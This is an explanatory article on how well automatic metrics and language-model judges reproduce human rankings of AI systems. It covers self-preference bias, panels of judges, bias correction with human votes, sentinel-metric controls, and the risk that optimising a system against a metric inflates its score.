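The voters' top four systems all came from Google or OpenAI, and their bottom three all came from Anthropic. Luna's preferences ran against that order, which helps explain its very poor ranking. Flash-Lite and Haiku also had large preferences, but theirs exaggerated the voters' order. These two judges may favor the same qualities as the voters, but more consistently. Or they may be biased against Anthropic's style in a way that didn't hurt their rankings of this set of systems. Testing them on a set in which voters ranked an Anthropic system first would help distinguish these explanations.

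Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured systems from their own developer, while Haiku did the opposite. Arena (2026), the company that runs Chatbot Arena, reports that language-model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses. Gera and colleagues found some cases of self-preference but no consistent pattern.

Self-preference is also easy to overestimate. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer, but it might have been just as likely to choose another model's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, and only 51% of their initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. For a ranking, the cause of the bias matters less than its size, because a judge that overrates one system will misplace it whatever the reason.

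### When several judges agree

A developer without human votes can check a judge's verdict by running a second judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper models, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, a single judge's significant verdicts matched the voters 80% of the time. When two judges' verdicts were both significant and favored the same system, they matched the voters 90% of the time.

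All of the gain came from pairing Luna with a better judge.

| Judges | Verdicts on the 23 clear pairs | Same winner as voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 |

Requiring Luna and Haiku to agree would have helped a developer who started with Luna, because it removed six of Luna's seven wrong verdicts and kept all seven right ones. It would have hurt a developer who started with Haiku, who would have lost 15 of Haiku's 22 right verdicts and kept its only wrong one. Without human votes, the developer can't know which case applies. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite changed nothing, because both made the same single mistake.

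A majority vote of all five judges did no better than the best single judge. It gave a significant verdict on 21 of the 23 clear pairs, matched the voters on 20, and had a τ of 0.78 over the nine systems.

Adding judges to a panel helps less than one might expect because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine leading models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using data with 100 human labels per item. The panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

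Even unanimous judges can often disagree with human voters. Han and Kim cite an analysis by Arena's team in which twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026. When all twelve picked the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter.

Each of those items had only one vote, so the nearly 40% of votes that went against the twelve judges don't show that the judges were wrong that often. If 60.6% of users preferred the judges' choice on every such item, the judges would match the majority every time, yet single votes would still go against them at the same rate. Two random users would then agree only about 52% of the time. The actual disagreement may come from both bias shared by the judges and differences between users.

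Han and Kim ran into the same difficulty. All three cheaper judges disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of the items where each of them named a winner. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened on only 3.5%. The gap is weaker evidence of shared bias than it seems, because a simple example shows that independent judges could produce a similar one.

Suppose a voter picks the answer that most people prefer 75% of the time, and each of three judges does so 90% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge then disagrees with the voter on 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 30% of items. All three disagree with the voter on about 18% of items, mostly when the voter has picked the less popular answer. Multiplying the three 30% rates would give only 2.7%.

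Collecting several votes on each item would show how much of the disagreement comes from unusual voters. Han and Kim found some signs that differences between voters accounted for much of it. All the judges disagreed with the voter less often when the human gap between two systems was larger. Once averaging had reduced the noise from single votes, the three judges shared only one wrong verdict on the 23 clear pairs.

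### Using human votes to correct a judge

A tester can use a small number of human votes to estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge gives system A a 45% win rate against system B over 10,000 items, and people vote on another 400 items that the judge has also assessed. If A wins 54% of those 400 according to the people and 44% according to the judge, the correction adds 10 points, which raises A's win rate to 55% and makes A the winner instead of B.

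This method, known as prediction-powered inference, removes the bias on average, but the correction is itself an estimate from only 400 votes. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are a poor guide to the votes. Dorner and colleagues show that its variance, compared with that of the human votes alone, is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{corrected}}}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{votes only}}} = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{1+n/N}$$

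where $n$ is the number of human votes, $N$ is the number of additional judge verdicts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the votes. With unlimited verdicts, the ratio falls to $1-\rho^2$. If the judge and the voters each choose both systems equally often, $\rho$ equals twice the agreement rate minus 1.

| Judge's agreement with votes | Correlation | 400 votes become worth | Human votes saved |
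|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.08 | 403 | under 1% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 476 | 16% |
| 85% | 0.70 | 784 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 2,105 | 81% |

A judge that agrees with human raters 70% of the time, roughly the rate of the best judge in Han and Kim's study, would reduce the number of human votes needed by only about a sixth. A judge with the 85% agreement rate from MT-Bench would reduce it by about half.

Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge gives. When such a judge marks an answer wrong, it is at least as likely to be mistaken as the model, so its verdicts contain limited information about the model. In their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, larger reductions were rare and occurred only when leading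 models judged much weaker ones.

This limit matters most for new models, which may be better than any available judge. Human votes on older systems can't simply replace votes on new ones, because a judge's bias differs from system to system. A correction estimated on systems A and B could make the verdict on a sixth system worse. The tester needs enough human votes on every system in the ranking to bring the remaining bias in each system's score below half the smallest gap the ranking has to resolve.

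## What a match percentage can and cannot show

Suppose the developer of system A wants to know whether to replace it with a new system, F. The developer has the metric from the five-system example, which matched the raters on 80% of pairs, but no human ratings of F. Letting the metric decide depends on three premises:

1. The human verdicts reflect the quality that the developer cares about.
2. The metric reproduces those verdicts on the tested pairs.
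3. Future pairs will resemble the tested ones.

If all three premises hold, the metric can stand in for human raters and should make mistakes about as often as it did in the test. The match rate is direct evidence only for the second.

The first premise fails if the raters rewarded something other than what the developer needs, such as polish instead of correctness. Evidence for the premise could come from a second group of raters with relevant expertise, or from tasks with answers that the tester can check. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language-model judges on several sets of individual comparisons. MT-Bench's labels record which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench's record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 on MT-Bench (Cohen's κ = 0.47) but twentieth on JudgeBench (κ = 0.28), while Claude Opus 4.6's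 κ rose from 0.49 to 0.88. A judge that predicts preferences well may therefore be poor at recognising correct answers.

The second premise fails if the match rate came from luck with a few systems, or from pairs that the metric had helped to choose, as with Microsoft's BLEU-screened models. The best support for the premise is a similar result on new systems. Getting the same verdicts when the judge is run again is not enough, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also be perfectly repeatable. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but strongly preferred one position in the prompt. Across pairs shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would pick each position half the time, but Qwen's choices were 19 percentage points away from that.

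Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, they equate 85% agreement with a κ of about 0.48 and attribute the difference to chance. But if each answer wins about half the time, correcting for chance only lowers 85% agreement to a κ of (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out.

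The third premise is the hardest to support. It requires that whatever made the metric agree with the raters still correlate with quality in future systems, which may otherwise differ from the tested ones.

### Ranking systems without reading their outputs

A rule that ranks chatbots by release date, newest first, could match human raters on most pairs in a set of systems from several years, because newer models tend to be better. The first two premises would then hold, but the developer could not use the rule to learn whether F is better than A. The rule would pick F because it is newer, even if every answer from F were gibberish.

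Rules like this can work because good systems are often good in many ways at once. Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) found in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* that human scores for supposedly separate criteria, such as content and readability, predicted each other well. They suggest that systems have some "latent inherent goodness". A rule can therefore reach a respectable match rate by picking the winner on any trait that tends to accompany this goodness, such as a recent release date, a large model or long answers.

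A tester can score such rules on the same pairs as the metric to see how much of the match rate they could explain. The table shows the results for the five-system example, using invented dates, sizes and answer lengths.

| Ranking rule | Order | Same winner as raters | Same winner as metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | B, A, D, C, E | 80% | |
| Newest first | A, B, D, C, E | 90% | 90% |
| Largest model first | A, C, D, B, E | 80% | 60% |
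| Longest answers first | B, D, A, C, E | 70% | 90% |

Release date matches the raters' choices more often than the metric does, so the metric's 80% is no evidence that it responds to answer quality. The metric also matches answer length more often than it matches the raters. With only five systems, this could be a coincidence, but a result like this would be a good reason to investigate.

A pair is informative only when the metric and the simple rule pick different winners. The metric differs from the length rule only on A and D, where the metric is right, and from the date rule only on A and B, where the date rule is right. A useful test needs many more such pairs, so the tester should include older systems that people still like, small systems that beat larger ones, and good systems that give short answers. The tester should also fix each rule's direction in advance, because choosing the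 better of "longest first" and "shortest first" after seeing the results guarantees a match rate of at least 50% when there are no ties.

A high score for a simple rule doesn't prove that the metric relies on the same feature. If better systems write longer answers, even a perfect metric will often favor longer answers. To separate the two explanations, a tester can pad some answers without adding content and check whether the metric's scores rise. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, so length may be a smaller problem for recent judges than for older ones. But they used only one prompt for comparing answers, and another prompt could produce a different result.

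### Metrics deprived of the information they need

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduces a more demanding control, three "sentinel metrics" trained to predict human scores from incomplete information. One uses only the source text, another only the reference translation, and the third only the translation under evaluation. The third can assess fluency but not whether the translation means the same as the source. A sound test should therefore rank all three low.

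WMT's 2023 test of how well metrics score individual translations ranked the translation-only sentinel tenth, above strong metrics such as COMET and BLEURT-20. On one measure for Chinese–English, even the source-only sentinel, which gives every translation of a sentence the same score, ranked above GEMBA-MQM.

This happened because the measure pooled translations of different sentences. Some sentences are harder to translate, so a metric could do well by giving low scores to all translations of hard sentences. When Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same sentence, the source-only sentinel dropped to last place and GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first.

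Some leading metrics may have learned the same shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores correlated at 0.75 with those of the source-only sentinel but at only 0.65 with the human scores. The metric almost never gave a translation longer than 400 characters a score above 0.9, although people rated many of these translations as perfect or nearly so. The sentinels and XCOMET have similar designs and training data, which probably explains part of the correlation.

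Comparing whole systems on the same inputs removes this shortcut, because every system has the same mix of easy and hard sentences. But fluency can still be enough to pick the winner. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) included the sentinels in WMT's 2024 test. The table shows soft pairwise accuracy for whole systems.

| Metric | English–German | English–Spanish | Japanese–Chinese |
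|---|---|---|---|
| Best metric for that language pair | 0.905 | 0.838 | 0.911 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.610 |
| BLEU | 0.736 | 0.512 | 0.740 |

For English–Spanish, the best metric scored only about 5 points higher than a sentinel metric that had no access to the source text. This result is weak evidence that the leading metrics check a translation's meaning, though they may well do so. The Japanese–Chinese result is much better evidence, because the sentinel scored badly there.

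Lavie and colleagues reported that in 2025 the translation-only sentinel, used as a control, had a match rate of 57.3% on whole systems, compared with 84.9% for GPT-4.1. The sentinel's soft accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.68 when they left out translation systems that developers might have tuned using metrics. A control's performance depends on the languages and systems tested, so testers need to run it on their own data instead of citing someone else's result.

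Sentinels can also expose problems in the measures researchers use to compare metrics. Nobody knows the true ranking of metrics, but a measure that ranks a sentinel near the top is probably flawed. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* uses this reasoning to choose between measures for individual translations. The translation-only sentinel ranked anywhere from sixth to sixteenth, depending on the measure.

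Perrella and colleagues used another kind of sentinel to test tie calibration, the method that treats small differences in a metric's scores as ties. They added random noise to GEMBA-MQM's scores, too small to change the order of any two different scores. The noise cannot make the metric better, yet GEMBA-MQM's calibrated accuracy rose significantly when the human scores contained few ties. With no human ties, the noisy version would have ranked second and the original second to last. Noise breaks ties, which a threshold cannot do, so calibration helps metrics with many possible scores more than those with few. This weakens the argument that calibration is fair because it helps every metric equally.

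### Rankings that track correct answers

When tasks have known answers, researchers can directly check whether a judge's preferences track quality. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) does this with five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, factual knowledge and reasoning. Remeli and Hardt removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. A small language model, gpt-oss-20b, then picked the more convincing of two answers without access to the answer key. They used its choices to rank the models by Bradley–Terry strength and compared this ranking with the models' accuracy.

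On four benchmarks, the two rankings agreed on 91% to 94% of model pairs. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, they agreed on 80%, although the judge could answer only 4.9% of the questions itself. When the same judge marked each answer right or wrong on its own, agreement on SimpleQA fell to 62%. Remeli and Hardt removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. This makes ranking easier, but they report that it had little effect on the results.

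In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not decide the winner. Rankings based only on these comparisons still put an average of 84% of model pairs in the same order as accuracy did. Remeli and Hardt traced part of this agreement to "echo", in which a model fails to stop after its final answer and repeats itself. Less accurate models did this more often, and judges disliked it.

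To show that echo caused the preference, they edited 500 pairs of answers from BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and had OpenAI's o3 judge them. Before the edit, o3 preferred answer A 65% of the time. Adding repetition to A cut that share to 29%, and adding it to B raised the share to 81%. When only one answer was correct, the effect was much smaller, at 7 percentage points, and may have been zero, since the 95% interval ran from a 21-point drop to a 6-point rise.

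Remeli and Hardt argue that style and bias might distort the size of a model's lead but have little effect on the ranking, and that avoiding echo is itself a sign of quality. Correcting for answer length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed the rankings only slightly. A plain-language summary of *Correct Looks Better* concludes that side-by-side comparisons are more reliable than recent debates have suggested, but calls for more work to make sure they can't be easily tricked.

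That caveat matters because a developer could train a model to stop repeating itself without making it more accurate. Averaged over the two edits, the answer without added repetition won about 76% of the time. Suppose two models are equally accurate but only one repeats itself. If the other model won 76% of the 58% of comparisons that correctness can't decide, and the two split the rest evenly, it would win 0.58 × 76% + 0.42 × 50%, or about 65%, of the judge's comparisons despite being no more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models that developers had optimised to win comparisons, or open-ended tasks with no correct answer.

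### Several metrics that agree

Developers often report several metrics and take agreement among them as extra support. Colombo and colleagues looked at nine datasets from translation, summarization, dialogue and image description. For each input, they ranked the systems' outputs by each automatic metric and by each human criterion, then counted how often two rankings put a pair of outputs in the same order.

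| Rankings compared | Average share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Two human criteria | 84% |
| Two automatic metrics | 80% |
| A human criterion and an automatic metric | 65% |

The automatic metrics agreed with each other far more often than with people. Even a model trained on all of their scores predicted the human scores poorly. Its correlation with them rarely exceeded 0.4, and human ratings on other criteria were much better predictors. So if three such metrics all score the same system highest, the second and third add little evidence.

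The high agreement between human criteria may be partly artificial. In some of these datasets, including SummEval, the same people scored an output on every criterion, so a good overall impression could have raised all of its scores. The 65% is also a match rate for outputs on single inputs, not for whole systems. Colombo and colleagues left out metrics based on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so their results may not apply to newer judges. But language-model judges also tend to share mistakes, as Kohli found with a panel of nine.

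### Claims that need their own tests

A metric with a high match rate can still be unreliable on individual outputs. GPT-4.1 had the highest match rate for whole systems in WMT's 2025 test, but its calibrated accuracy on individual translations was 48.9%, slightly below the translation-only sentinel's 49.4%. GPT-4.1 also missed many complete failures. Some systems that should have translated into Bhojpuri produced a mixture of languages. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric detected translations that a human annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which penalises both missed failures and false alarms. On Bhojpuri, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 39%, compared with 78% for a second human annotator.

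Metrics can be just as unreliable at the top of the scale. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) tested whether metrics could identify translations in which people had marked no errors, and found that the metrics often rated quality too high or too low. A developer who plans to filter individual outputs therefore needs to test the metric on individual outputs at the filter's cut-off score.

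The match rate also doesn't show whether a larger lead means a larger improvement, because it uses only the sign of each difference. In the example, the metric puts A 4 points above D and 8 points above C, but the raters found a slightly larger gap between A and D (0.7) than between A and C (0.6). Conversion tables like the one in *Navigating the Metrics Maze* give the chance that people will prefer the leading system, but not how large a difference they will see. To learn that, the tester has to plot human differences against metric differences on new pairs and check how closely the points follow a line or curve.

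A high match rate on familiar systems also may not carry over to new kinds of system. When Lavie and colleagues removed the translation systems that developers might have tuned using metrics, COMET-22's soft accuracy rose by 6 points, while that of Command R7B, a small language model used as a judge, fell by 9. To check for this, a tester can hold out a whole family of systems, such as all those from one developer, choose the judge's prompt and settings using the other systems, and then calculate the match rate on pairs that include a held-out system. Han and Kim found large biases for and against particular developers, so this test should probably be routine for language-model judges.

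Optimisation can break a metric that has a perfect match rate. Suppose a metric's score $m$ for each output is the output's true quality $q$ plus an unrelated error $e$. On ordinary outputs the errors average out to zero, so with enough items the metric ranks every system correctly. Now a developer has a system write 100 candidate answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. If quality and error are normally distributed, with averages of zero and variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the expected quality of an answer with score $m$ is

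$$E[q \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\,m$$

If quality and error both have variance 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of about 3.5 but an average quality of only 1.8. The rest of the score is error, and averaging over more questions doesn't remove it, because the selection favours positive errors on every question. A rival system whose ordinary answers have an average quality of 2.5 would be better, but the metric would rank it lower because its average score would also be 2.5.

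This is why Kocmi and colleagues warned that WMT's automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that was used in its training. A developer who still wants to do so should first have people rate the outputs at several strengths of optimisation, such as when the metric picks the best of 1, 10 and 100 candidates. The metric is safe to optimise only as far as the human ratings keep rising with its scores.

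### When a low match rate is misleading

A low match rate can come from the test rather than the metric. Noise in the human ratings limits the score of even a perfect metric, and most metrics will look poor on a test made up of close pairs. The raters may also have judged a different quality from the one the metric measures.

All of these problems could have affected the results in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023). Wang and colleagues compared six systems that summarize medical studies, and concluded that the rankings from common metrics were unrelated to the human rankings, or even opposed to them. Annotators checked several qualities separately, including whether a summary described the same patients, treatments and outcomes as a reference summary. Five raters also chose between pairs of summaries.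 The table converts the published rankings into match rates over the 15 system pairs. It includes PIO-Overlap, a metric Wang and colleagues proposed for comparing the patients, treatments and outcomes in two summaries.

| Human ranking | ROUGE | PIO-Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 53% | 67% |
| Fluency | 60% | 60% |
| Same patients, treatments and outcomes | 27% | 93% |
| Same direction of effect | 40% | 67% |

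PIO-Overlap looks excellent or mediocre depending on which human ranking it is compared with. Its 67% on overall preference is a poor reason to reject it as a check on whether summaries describe the right patients and treatments. But its 93% needs to be confirmed on other systems, because it is the highest result among many combinations of metric and human ranking.

A random order of six systems would score 27% or lower, as ROUGE did, about 14% of the time. The human preference ranking was also unstable. When Wang and colleagues resampled the raters' choices, the new rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.72 with the original. The study gives no reason to trust ROUGE for this task, but it can't establish that ROUGE ranks medical summarizers backwards.

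A metric can also be poor at comparing systems but useful for something else. CometKiwi's match rate in WMT's 2025 test was 51.5%, hardly better than guessing. Yet only three automatic metrics had a better average score than CometKiwi in the six language pairs where Lavie and colleagues looked for complete failures. A developer could reasonably reject CometKiwi for choosing between systems and still use it to flag bad translations for human review.

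### What to report with a match rate

Readers can judge what a match rate supports only if the tester also states:

- which systems the test compared, how the tester chose them, and whether anyone had used the metric to select or train them
- who the raters were, what they judged, and how many ratings each system received
- how item scores became winners, including the treatment of ties
- the number of systems and pairs, with results grouped by the size of the human gap
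- a confidence interval, and whether it covers new items, new systems or both
- coverage, if the metric left any pairs without a verdict
- the match rates of simple controls, such as release date, model size and answer length, on the same pairs
- the exact version of the metric or judge, its prompt and settings, and how many alternatives the tester tried
- any results on held-out system families, edited outputs and systems optimised against the metric
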